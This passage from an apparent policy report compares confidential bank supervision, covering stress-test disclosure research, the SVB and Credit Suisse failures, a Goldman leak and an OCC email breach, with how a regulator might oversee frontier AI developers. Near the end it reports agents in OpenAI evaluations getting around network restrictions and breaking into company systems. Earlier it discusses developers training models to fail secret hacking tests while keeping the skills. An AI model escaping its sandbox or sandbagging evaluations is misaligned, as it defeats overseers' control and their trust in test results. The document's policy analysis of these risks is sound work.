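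*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) applied this method to the 19 banking groups in the first stress test, in 2009. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which groups would need more capital, but not how much. The larger a group's shortfall was relative to what investors had expected, the more negative its abnormal returns were. Supervisors with access to the banks' records had therefore measured shortfalls that investors could only partly predict.

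Liberty Street Economics (2011), in a post by Morgan, suggests that this information may have helped calm the panic. That is plausible but harder to establish, because the sample covers only 19 groups in a single crisis and the researchers had to estimate how large a shortfall investors expected from each. The Treasury's promise of capital would also have reassured investors whatever the results.

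Later stress tests are harder to study because investors know the dates in advance and form expectations about the results. A bank's shares may rise after a poor result if investors had feared a worse one, and may not move if they had guessed correctly. When researchers average the price changes across banks, gains and losses can cancel out even though investors have learned a great deal. One way to avoid this is to measure the size of each reaction regardless of its direction.

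Hirtle and Kovner review the research and conclude that supervisory disclosures inform investors, but that the effect of disclosure is difficult to separate from changes in supervision and regulation made at the same time, such as the tighter capital rules that followed the financial crisis. Share price movements also show only that investors noticed the results, not that the bank became safer.

### Whether comparison adds anything

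The evidence that supervisors benefit from comparing banks is much weaker. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors who oversee many banks may spread good practice among them, but acknowledge that their method can't show which supervisory actions made banks safer.

Their study was also unlikely to detect such an effect. The time records omit hours that examiners did not assign to a particular bank and all work by Board staff in Washington, who help run horizontal reviews. The sample does not include the largest banks, which these reviews often cover. If an examiner learns something at a top-ranked bank and a colleague uses it at a lower-ranked one, both banks become safer and the measured difference between them shrinks.

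*The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* (Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, 2014) examined how enforcement against banks affects the local economy. It found that severe actions against banks operating in a single local market temporarily reduced income growth and the number of businesses in the county, and raised unemployment. The study did not look at effects on rival banks, so it doesn't show whether they learned anything from the enforcement.

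Supervisors could themselves test the effect of showing banks how they compare with others. After the deposit review in the earlier example, the Federal Reserve could send the anonymous range of estimates to three of the six banks immediately and to the other three a year later, then check whether the first group improved its methods sooner. Six banks would be too few for a reliable answer, so the experiment would have to be repeated over several reviews. An AI regulator would have about as few firms, and might never have enough for such a statistical study.

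### What secrecy hides from researchers

Outsiders can't easily study horizontal reviews because the findings are confidential. Hirtle and colleagues could use examiners' time records and counts of MRAs because they worked at the New York Fed, and researchers elsewhere can't check their results without the same data. Kandrac and Schlusche worked at the Federal Reserve Board, although they relied mainly on a historical accident and the institutions' financial reports. Much of the best research on supervision therefore comes from supervisors' own employees. This doesn't justify dismissing the research, but outsiders can't know whether less flattering results went unpublished.

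Counts of public enforcement actions can also mislead. According to a Brookings count reported by Banking Dive, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC together took an average of 341 enforcement actions a year from 2017 to 2019, and 263 from 2023 to 2025. The Federal Reserve's average fell from 81 to 42. The banks it supervises may have behaved better, or it may have become more lenient. It may also have dealt with more problems through confidential MRAs, in which case the public count would fall even if supervision were as strict as before.

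Secrecy also makes it hard to test whether secrecy keeps banks candid. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Supervisory enforcement actions since FIRREA and FDICIA*, some people expected examiners to be less forthcoming with their conclusions once enforcement orders were public. But much of the evidence remained confidential, because supervisors disclosed only the final action, not the findings behind it. Kleymenova and Tomy could count orders and measure deposits, but they couldn't observe whether banks told their examiners less after 1989. A law creating a confidential AI regulator could allow such research by requiring the agency to open its older findings to approved outsiders.

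## Formal models of what a supervisor should keep secret

Outsiders have little data on secret findings, so much of the argument about when to publish them relies on economic models. These models can show what must be true for secrecy to help, but not how much it matters in practice. Some are about banks and the investors and depositors who might pull their money out. Others are about rivals racing to build a dangerous technology, who might take more risks if they knew how close the others were.

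### The Hirshleifer effect

Information can do harm if it arrives before people have agreed to share a risk. Suppose one farmer has land on a hill and another in a valley. In a wet year the hill produces 150 sacks of corn and the valley 50, in a dry year the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally likely. If the farmers agree in advance to split the combined harvest equally, each is sure of 100 sacks. If a reliable forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who expects 150 will refuse to share, and the other will be left with 50. The forecast therefore removes their insurance without changing the total harvest.

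Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that people who dislike risk would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. The result depends on their not being able to use the news productively. If the forecast let each farmer plant a better crop and harvest 50 more sacks, even the unlucky one would have 100.

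Hirshleifer also showed that early knowledge can make one person much richer without increasing total wealth. In his numerical example, someone who secretly learns that next year will be good sells his claims to corn that would be delivered only if the year were bad, which only he knows are worthless. He ends up with 333 units of corn instead of 200, at the expense of the people who traded with him. This is a reason to restrict how people use confidential supervisory information, as well as whether they publish it.

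Banks also share risk, partly by lending to one another. The survey *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) lists damage to this interbank market among the drawbacks of publishing stress test results.

### When to publish results and when to pool banks

A regulator pools banks when it describes several in the same way, so that investors can't tell them apart. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, asked when a regulator that knows each bank's condition should pool them. In their model, disclosing too much destroys risk sharing, but investors who know too little may refuse to deal with any bank.

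An invented example shows both dangers. Four banks will each close unless they immediately raise $100 million, which they can do only by selling their assets. Investors know the value of each set of assets but not which bank holds it, so they pay the average value across the banks they can't tell apart. Each bank will accept any price that keeps it open.

| What the regulator announces | Normal times: assets worth $140m, $120m, $100m and $60m | Bad times: assets worth $120m, $100m, $80m and $40m |
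|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each bank raises $105m and all four survive | Each bank is offered $85m and none survives |
| Which bank is weakest | The other three raise $120m each and survive | The other three raise $100m each and survive |
| Every bank's value | Three survive | Two survive |

In normal times, the regulator saves the most banks by disclosing nothing, because the strong banks' assets raise the average enough to save even the weakest. In bad times the average is too low for that, and the regulator does best by exposing only the weakest bank. An earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper reached the same general conclusion, that no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times. The published version adds that the best policy can be full disclosure, no disclosure or a single cut-off, as in the example. The best policy can also have several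 cut-offs, or a rule under which a stronger bank doesn't always get a better description.

This advice fits the decision to publish named results in 2009, when investors already doubted every large bank. The Richmond Fed similarly argued that a crisis stress test is meant to restore confidence, which it can do only if the public sees the results, while routine examinations have a different purpose. But a regulator following this advice must be able to tell normal times from bad ones, and investors may take its decision to start publishing as a sign that times are bad.

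### Why publication can make banks less candid

Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argues that disclosing what supervisors learn about banks would make that information more expensive to collect. One reason would be that banks would become less candid, which courts also fear. Prescott is responding to the argument that supervisors should disclose their findings because it seems wasteful for investors to repeat examinations that supervisors have already paid for.

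Suppose Harbour Bancorp discovers a weakness that would cost $1 million to fix. If it hides the weakness and examiners find it, it must pay for the fix and a $9 million fine. Harbour compares the certain cost of honesty with the expected cost of hiding:

*cost of honesty = chance of discovery × cost if discovered*

At a 10 per cent chance of discovery, concealment and honesty each have an expected cost of $1 million, so honesty is cheaper if the chance is any higher. Suppose the supervisor also publishes every weakness, and the publicity raises Harbour's borrowing costs by $5 million. Honesty then costs $6 million and discovery $15 million, so examiners need more than a 40 per cent chance of finding the weakness to make honesty cheaper. They must either inspect far more thoroughly or ask for a much larger fine.

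Prescott also defends the rule that banks may not publish their own examination reports, even favourable ones. He concludes that voluntary publication has effectively the same result as making supervisors publish. If publication were optional for the four banks in normal times, the bank with assets worth $140 million would reveal its value to get a better price. Investors would then value the other three at their average of about $93 million, too little for any of them to survive. The banks worth $120 million and $100 million would therefore have to publish too, and investors would know that the one bank that had not published was the weakest.

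The FDIC and OCC proposals of 2026 could cause a small version of the same problem. Once a bank is free to show its rating to potential merger partners, they may take a refusal as a sign that the rating is bad.

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) models a regulator that can keep stress test results secret or disclose them. Under secrecy, the regulator gets truthful reports by being lenient with the banks that make them, but investors know this and charge banks more to borrow. Under disclosure, the regulator must monitor more and set capital requirements that are too high and fit each bank's risks less closely. Berlin finds that disclosure is better when the regulator's own model is relatively inaccurate.

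### Why hiding the test is not always best

The usual case for hiding stress-test models is that banks would otherwise game them. Daniel Tarullo made this case as a Federal Reserve governor in a 2016 speech quoted in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). But Leitner and Williams (2023) showed in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that secrecy can also deter good investments. They assume that a bank avoids some assets because it fears failing the test, and that some of those assets would benefit society.

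Suppose a bank could earn $10 million by lending to sound small businesses. It doesn't know how the supervisor's model treats such loans, and thinks they have a 50 per cent chance of making it fail the stress test. Failing would cost it $30 million. On average it would lose $5 million by lending, so it doesn't lend. If the supervisor reveals that the model treats these loans as safe, the bank will lend. But it may then also lend to weak businesses that the model can't distinguish from sound ones.

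The regulator can instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failing falls to 20 per cent, the bank gains $4 million on average by lending. Leitner and Williams find that an easier test can solve the problem of too little investment, but some disclosure may still be better, for example when capital shortfalls aren't very costly. An easier test may also pass banks that ought to hold more capital.

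Their result makes the case for secrecy weaker than Tarullo's argument suggests, though it doesn't show that the Federal Reserve was right to publish its models in full. The best policy depends on how far secrecy reduces good lending and how far disclosure increases bad lending, and the model doesn't measure either effect.

### When knowing a rival's position is dangerous

Models of technological races replace the investor with a competitor. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, considered several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Precautions slow it down:

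*score = capability − safety*

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.8, it has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two developers, enmity is 1, the maximum capability is 2, and developer A has a capability of 1.6. If each developer knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set safety at half that capability, so A sets safety at 0.8 and wins against any weaker rival.

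If both capabilities are public, A's choice depends on its lead. Suppose B has a capability of 1.0 and A leads by 0.6. A will also set its safety at 0.6, because if it were any safer, B could overtake it by abandoning nearly all precautions. With a lead of 1 or more, A can be completely safe without being overtaken.

| B's capability | A's lead | Disaster risk if each knows only its own capability | Disaster risk if both capabilities are public |
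|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 20% | 0% |

Knowing a rival's position raises the risk when the race is close and lowers it when one side is far ahead. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the average disaster risk across all possible capabilities is 33 per cent when capabilities are private and 42 per cent when they are public. With a third developer, the risks are 50 and 53 per cent. But with only two developers, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is higher when capabilities are private (56 per cent) than when they are public (42 per cent).

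Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when developers don't even know their own capabilities. With two developers, the risk would be zero in both settings, because neither would know whether cutting corners was worthwhile. A regulator couldn't use this finding, because a threshold rule depends on developers finding out what their models can do.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar race between two states. Their model uses a number called decisiveness for how much a lead matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher has a chance of winning of about 52 per cent when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 88 per cent when it is 20.

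The more decisive the race, the more tempting it is to cut corners for a small lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is safer than private information when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In their main simulation, the two are about equally risky at a decisiveness of 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, and two close rivals that know each other's positions both take more care. If capabilities are private, a weak state still tends to cut corners because it fears being behind.

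Their historical examples include both effects. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built more. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented the race. But when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, publicly proving that it was slightly ahead, the United States hurried its own satellite programme. These few cases illustrate the model well but don't test it, since there is only one for each outcome it predicts.

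It is unclear how decisive the competition between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect competition to be highly decisive when a new technology is a version of an existing one, which describes most new AI models. But AI development has no obvious end point, and several companies can sell similar AI models at once. If a developer that loses the lead can regain it within months, a small lead is worth less than these formal models assume.

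Both papers may also understate the danger of telling rivals about a finding. They treat capability as fixed, so information affects only how cautious developers are, but a finding might also help B catch up. If B's capability rose from 1.0 to 1.3 in the first model, A's lead would fall to 0.3, and the risk under public information would rise from 40 to 70 per cent.

Neither model includes a regulator that can enforce a minimum level of safety. If a rule made every developer keep its safety at 0.9 or above, the disaster risk in the first model could not exceed 10 per cent, whatever developers knew about each other. A regulator therefore needs secrecy most where it can't enforce safeguards, for instance on foreign developers.

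Sharing some information might even encourage restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A supervisor that knew both developers' positions might be able to arrange such a deal without showing either one the other's test results.

### How a run differs from a race

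Knowledge at Wharton's *Avoiding the Slippery Slope Toward a Bank Run* explains, citing Goldstein, that even people who think a bank is sound may withdraw their money because of what other depositors may think. Bad news can therefore close a bank that would otherwise have survived. In a race between AI developers, the dangerous news is that rivals are close, and the harm can reach people who have nothing to do with any of the companies. News that one developer is far ahead may make the race safer.

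The argument for pooling banks does not carry over to this audience. Pooling works because investors will pay an average price that keeps weak banks open. An AI developer doesn't depend on investors confusing it with its rivals, and an average score would not necessarily make those rivals more cautious. Goldstein and Leitner recommend more disclosure in bad times, but this may be the wrong timing for AI, because a regulator that responded to a dangerous, close race by publishing scores could make developers cut more corners. The regulator might still need to warn the organizations that defend computer networks, which fall under Hirshleifer's exception because they can use the news to protect themselves.

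Prescott's argument about candour still holds, because it depends on what disclosure costs the firm, regardless of who reads the information. But secrecy may do less for candour in AI than in banking. Suppose that restricting a dangerous model costs its developer $20 million, publicity costs another $5 million, and the fine for hiding the capability is $9 million. To make honesty the cheaper choice, the regulator needs about a 74 per cent chance of discovering a hidden capability if it publishes findings, and about 69 per cent if it doesn't. The difference is small because the developer's main reason to hide the capability is the restriction, which applies even if the findings stay secret. The regulator also couldn't encourage honesty through leniency, as in Berlin's model, without weakening the threshold rule.

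The argument for hiding the test applies best to AI, because the test is hidden from the firm taking it. A developer that knew the exact hacking tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving similar skills intact. Complete secrecy would have a drawback here too, since a developer that couldn't tell what the regulator considered dangerous might hold back a harmless model. The regulator could publish the capability threshold and the kinds of skill it tests, but keep the tasks secret and change them regularly.

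The Hirshleifer effect also applies to agreement on the rules themselves. Before developers know who will reach a threshold first, each may accept a rule that restricts whoever does, much as the two farmers agree to share before they hear the forecast. Once A knows it is about to reach the threshold, it has a reason to oppose the rule. Legislators who want the developers' consent would therefore do better to agree on the threshold before anyone has a model close to it.

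## Failures of confidential supervision: ignored findings, leaks and breaches

Bank supervisors sometimes fail to act on what they learn or to keep it confidential, though economists who model bank secrecy generally assume they can do both. Supervisors recorded serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse for years without getting them fixed. A New York Fed employee gave confidential documents to a former colleague at Goldman Sachs, and intruders read the OCC's email for well over a year before the agency noticed.

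### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. Most of this money was uninsured. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. When SVB failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. Examiners had noticed most of the bank's important weaknesses well before then, including those in its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back).

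| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | The bank was growing very fast | Gave its liquidity the highest rating, "strong" |
| November 2021 | Its liquidity management had basic flaws | Issued six findings but left the ratings alone |
| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were weak | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
| August 2022 | It was failing its own liquidity stress tests | Downgraded it for the first time since at least 2017, but still called its liquidity satisfactory |
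| November 2022 | Its interest-rate models were unreliable | Issued one MRA and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | Rising rates had left it with large unrealized losses | Used it as an example in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board |

Of the 31 findings in the list published by the Federal Reserve, 13 concern technology, data or information security, six concern liquidity, and only one concerns interest-rate risk. That one was not among the 12 that required immediate attention. Examiners had seen weaknesses in this area since 2020, but until November 2022 they raised them only in advisories and conversations.

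Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, has said that supervisors were "distracted," according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The list of findings partly supports her view. A regulator would make the same mistake if it gave an AI developer 31 findings and listed the dangerous capability among the paperwork failures.

SVB also changed its tests when it disliked the results. It had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it got back under the limit by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which did not reduce the risk. It later made its liquidity stress tests less severe too. An AI developer could do something similar by choosing a weaker elicitation method after a worrying result, so a regulator would need to see the earlier results and the reasons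 for any change.

### Why supervisors were slow

Part of the delay came from the bank's growth. After SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, its supervision moved from the Federal Reserve's regional bank team to its large bank team. The regional team had about eight people, and its scheduled hours on SVB had fallen by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the regional team had not adapted to SVB's growth and that the handover was ineffective (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

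The new team considered lowering the bank's governance rating in autumn 2021. But the old team had rated the bank satisfactory in July, and officials thought they did not yet have enough evidence to reverse that rating. Officials also postponed the next ratings by six months. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure in those years to produce more proof before criticizing a bank, although no written policy required it.

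After downgrading SVB in August 2022, supervisors still needed a written agreement that set out what the bank had to fix. Officials in San Francisco, the Board's supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and California's regulator worked on it for more than seven months, and it was still a draft on the day the bank failed. California's financial regulator, Hewlett (2023), told senators that giving a bank time for repairs was normal but that "the timelines were not acceptable".

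Comparison with other banks did bring SVB to supervisors' attention. *Additional Topics*, another part of the Federal Reserve's review, describes a June 2022 report that listed the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to their capital. SVB was on the list and was bigger than any bank ranked above it. The report came nine months before SVB failed and is better evidence of early warning than most of the published horizontal reviews provide. The reviewers could not tell whether the report affected how anyone supervised the bank.

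A horizontal review may even have delayed action on SVB. When the bank failed its own liquidity tests in 2022, supervisors seem to have wanted to wait for a planned 2023 review of liquidity at several banks. That review found more problems, but SVB was already breaking a liquidity regulation, and the reviewers concluded that this alone should have led supervisors to demand immediate action. An AI regulator should likewise be able to act on a clear breach without first comparing the developer with its rivals.

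Supervisors had heard these criticisms before. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve drafted a report finding that its staff had identified deficiencies without always demanding swift correction. The New York Fed commissioned another that blamed a culture of consensus. Neither was formally completed, and both circulated mostly inside the Federal Reserve. Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "strong" for 2022, the year before SVB failed. Tarullo thinks such failures are likely to recur whoever leads the agencies, partly because agency leaders, Congress and the public find it hard to monitor what supervisors do.

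### What the released documents revealed

Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published 25 documents, including examination reports, ratings letters and the unfinished agreement. Most would normally have stayed confidential, but the Board explains in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* that the substantial public interest outweighed the need for secrecy. Outsiders could now see that examiners had rated the bank's liquidity "strong" in 2021 and found basic flaws in its management six months later.

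The release still left out the bank's responses to its examiners, as Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports* points out. The reviewers were Federal Reserve employees, though none had supervised SVB directly. They had under seven weeks, and in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) they warned that they were writing with hindsight and that a longer study might reach different conclusions. The banking blog bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the most interesting conclusions "also the most nebulous". The account of pressure on staff, for instance, depends heavily on unpublished interviews.

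Bowman has since ordered a new review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier one as expedited and limited in scope. But in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators question the independence of the consultancy she hired, Starling Trust Sciences. They say it has close ties to Randal Quarles, an earlier vice chair for supervision, who led the 2019 loosening of rules that several government reviews partly blamed for the failure. A second letter, from July, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites a report that the contractor had asked for more time. An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance who will investigate its failures and which records they will publish.

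### Whether publicity would have saved the bank

Publishing the liquidity findings in November 2021 might have helped. Interest rates had not yet risen, so SVB could have repaid any departing depositors by selling bonds without a large loss. The remaining depositors and the shareholders would have had a reason to press the bank to fix the problems. There is some evidence that supervisors would also have acted sooner, since American regulators intervened earlier once Congress made their formal orders public in 1989.

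A year later, publication would probably have caused the run it was meant to prevent. SVB's own announcement on 8 March 2023 set off a run. The next day's withdrawals, plus the $100 billion the bank expected to lose the day after, came to about 85 per cent of its deposits. Washington Mutual, by comparison, lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. In a cover letter to the review, Barr traced SVB's run to doubts about its solvency (Federal Reserve (2023)), and a published finding about its bond losses would have raised the same doubts. So the best time to publish was before the problem looked urgent, but officials had the least reason to consider publishing then.

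Publicizing a weakness in an AI model can also do harm if the developer hasn't fixed it yet. If a regulator announced that developer A's safeguards failed to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, attackers would have a reason to try A's model before it was fixed. Here too, the regulator would do better to get the weakness fixed first and publish afterwards, provided the developer can't postpone the repair indefinitely.

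SVB's supervisors had no deadline of this kind. An AI regulator would need one, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones on cyber capabilities. A regulator as slow as SVB's might finish its order against A just as the same capability became freely available. A threshold rule could instead restrict the model as soon as A's test reached the threshold. A would then have to prove that the restriction was unnecessary, whereas SVB's supervisors felt that the burden of proof was on them.

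The rule would also have to treat each new model as untested. SVB's good rating from when it was a smaller bank made a downgrade harder, and a developer's clean record with its previous model could have the same effect.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse failed even though Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, did escalate its concerns. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports that the agency carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 points that required action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. Since 2012, FINMA had issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank. By 2022 its officials were meeting the bank's leaders several times a month, and sometimes several times a week.

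FINMA went further than SVB's supervisors, imposing extra capital requirements on Credit Suisse and restricting parts of its business. But the bank never thoroughly fixed its risk management. It lost money through a series of scandals, including the collapse of Archegos, and customers lost confidence. Credit Suisse had met its capital and liquidity requirements, but in mid-March 2023 it was close to running out of cash, and the Swiss authorities backed its takeover by UBS.

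FINMA attributes part of the problem to its limited powers. It can't fine a bank, hold named senior managers responsible under a special regime, or regularly publish its enforcement proceedings. FINMA has an obvious interest in blaming its lack of powers. *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle?* (Wenger, 2025) reports that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's managers most, but also concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger. A few months before the rescue, FINMA itself had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning, the preparations for dealing with a bank's failure, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

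The case for publicity is weaker here than at SVB. The scandals were public for years, and the damage to the bank's reputation did not make it reform. FINMA reports that bonuses stayed high even in years of large losses and that shareholders made little use of their power over pay. The bad publicity did drive customers away, and the risk of that is the usual argument for secrecy. Publishing FINMA's proceedings might have embarrassed individual directors into acting, but it might also have caused the crisis sooner.

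The 382 points are a warning to AI regulators not to measure supervision by the number of findings. A better measure would be how many serious findings the developer had fixed, how long each took, and whether an independent retest confirmed the fix. The regulator would also need powers between a reprimand and a ban. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators of AI can look and warn but cannot stop anything, which leaves them with less authority than FINMA had. The paper proposes a supervisor with the power to stop a model, and public summaries that confirm a decision record exists and say whether anyone challenged the decision. The evidence would stay with the supervisor. Such a summary could show that a serious warning was still unanswered without telling attackers what it was about.

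### The leak to Goldman Sachs

In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, who had worked at the New York Fed for about seven years. He was soon advising a Goldman client, a bank he had supervised at the Fed. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, gave him confidential documents, and Bansal shared some of the information at Goldman. The firm discovered this within months, dismissed Bansal and a more senior banker, and informed the regulators.

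New York's Department of Financial Services fined Goldman $50 million in October 2015 for failing to supervise Bansal properly. For three years, Goldman also had to turn down new consulting work that required the department's permission to see confidential information. In August 2016 the Federal Reserve fined the firm another $36.3 million, saying that its staff had used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win business. Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to theft of government property, and neither went to prison.

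The three-year restriction took away Goldman's access to the kind of information it had failed to protect. An AI regulator could likewise restrict a developer that used a leaked finding, for example by withholding the comparisons that other developers receive.

Publishing every supervisory finding would have left Gross little to leak, but it might also have caused a run by depositors on a bank that had done nothing wrong in the affair. New York's regulator found a reasonable compromise by publishing Goldman's misconduct and the penalty without naming the client bank. An AI regulator could similarly announce a leak without describing the capability.

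Banks and their supervisors find it hard to do without each other's former staff. Someone who has worked inside a bank knows where it might hide a problem, and a former examiner knows what supervisors expect. AI has far fewer employers than banking, so a regulator would probably have to hire testers from the companies it regulated and would lose some to those companies. Suppose one of its testers spends a year comparing developers A and B, then joins B. She remembers which tools made A's model succeed at hacking, but a log of downloaded files would not reveal this because she takes no documents.

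The regulator could reduce the risk by letting most testers see only one developer's methods and having only a small group compare methods across developers. Members of that group could agree to take a year of paid leave before joining any developer whose methods they had compared. A year might be long enough to protect most test scores, but not the most dangerous methods. The leave would also be expensive and might deter the best candidates.

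Besides leaks, close contact between staff and firms risks regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to favour the firms they oversee. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, joined the board of the San Francisco Fed in January 2019, while its staff were supervising his bank. The reviewers found no unethical behaviour by supervisors, and officials in Washington handled several of SVB's applications because of his position. Still, the arrangement was awkward for any examiner who wanted to criticize the bank.

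A more recent allegation appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, which describes a letter about reports that Bowman may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained. The senators want her to answer these reports, which have not been established as fact. Secrecy makes such claims hard to settle because the public can't see whether the examiners' criticisms were justified. With only three or four large developers to supervise, an AI regulator would hear from the same few executives constantly. It could protect its testers by recording every complaint executives make about them and letting an inspector general read the records.

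### The breach of OCC email

In February 2025 the OCC discovered that someone had used an administrative account to get into its employees' mailboxes. Bloomberg News later reported that the intruders had been reading the email of about 100 officials since mid-2023 and had access to about 150,000 messages. In April the OCC told Congress that the breach was a major incident and that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that it used in examinations.

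JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded to the breach by pausing some electronic file sharing with the OCC, according to Bloomberg. Banks have little choice about answering their supervisor, but they can respond slowly or insist on showing documents in person. The breach therefore affected how openly banks dealt with their supervisor, as well as the secrecy of their information. An AI developer with a newly discovered hacking method would have even more reason to hesitate before emailing it to an official.

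On 16 July 2026 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve committed to notifying affected banks of any potential or confirmed material breach of CSI within 72 hours of discovery, unless the law prevents it (FDIC, 2026). Examiners will also use stricter procedures for the most sensitive material, such as reading it at the bank instead of copying it to their agency's systems. The announcement doesn't mention the OCC breach, but both measures address weaknesses that the breach exposed.

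The reading-room approach is probably the more valuable of the two, because an intruder can't steal a document from an agency's server if it was never stored there. The 72 hours for giving notice begin only when the agency discovers the breach, and the OCC's intruders had gone unnoticed for more than a year and a half. Prompt notice in February 2025 would have helped banks change passwords and look for misuse, but it could not have recovered the emails.

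A regulator can notify banks of a breach promptly without telling everyone what the thieves took. The OCC announced the intrusion within weeks and caused no obvious run, perhaps because it didn't name the banks whose secrets were in the emails. If it had published the stolen findings, the weaker banks might have been harmed first by the theft and then by depositors withdrawing their money. An AI regulator should notify the developers at once and make the breach public, but keep the stolen methods out of the announcement. If the thieves could use those methods, it would also have to warn the organizations most exposed to an attack, such as hospitals and power companies.

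A central store of several developers' findings would be a better target for thieves than any one company, because a single theft would reveal which method worked best. But a regulator needs to see methods side by side to compare them. It could leave the detailed records with each developer, send the same testers to read them on-site, and bring back only scores and a short note on how thorough each test was. If it had to compare full methods, it could do so on a computer with no outside connection and then delete them. These precautions would slow the work and make old conclusions harder to recheck.

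The models being examined could themselves break into a regulator's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of the AI company Hugging Face. Engineers noticed unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A regulator that ran its own hacking tests would therefore have to keep them on separate machines from its findings and authorize someone to stop a test at the first unexplained connection.

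## Confidential channels that AI developers already use

Frontier developers already share a good deal of unpublished information, though no agency yet examines them the way the Federal Reserve examines banks. They give some of it to governments because a law requires it, and some to government testers or private evaluators by agreement. In the United States, the officials with legal authority receive mainly summaries and incident reports. Private evaluators working inside the companies see more than any other outsiders, but they can't order the companies to act.

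### Reports that the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If the risk is serious enough, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has little experience of using them.

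In July 2025, independent experts gave the Commission a code of practice that offers developers a recognized way to comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a description of their safety procedures and, by the time they release a model, a report on it that includes its test results. The code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so Developer B, which scored 3 out of 20 with a simple set-up in the earlier example, would have to justify that set-up to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's duties apply to every developer that sells in Europe.

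Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. The AI Office can compare developers because it receives similar reports from several of them, but it has no duty to conduct anything like a horizontal review. The public sees a list of the models with systemic risk and, in some cases, summaries of the developers' reports. An order to withdraw one developer's model would not restrict another's.

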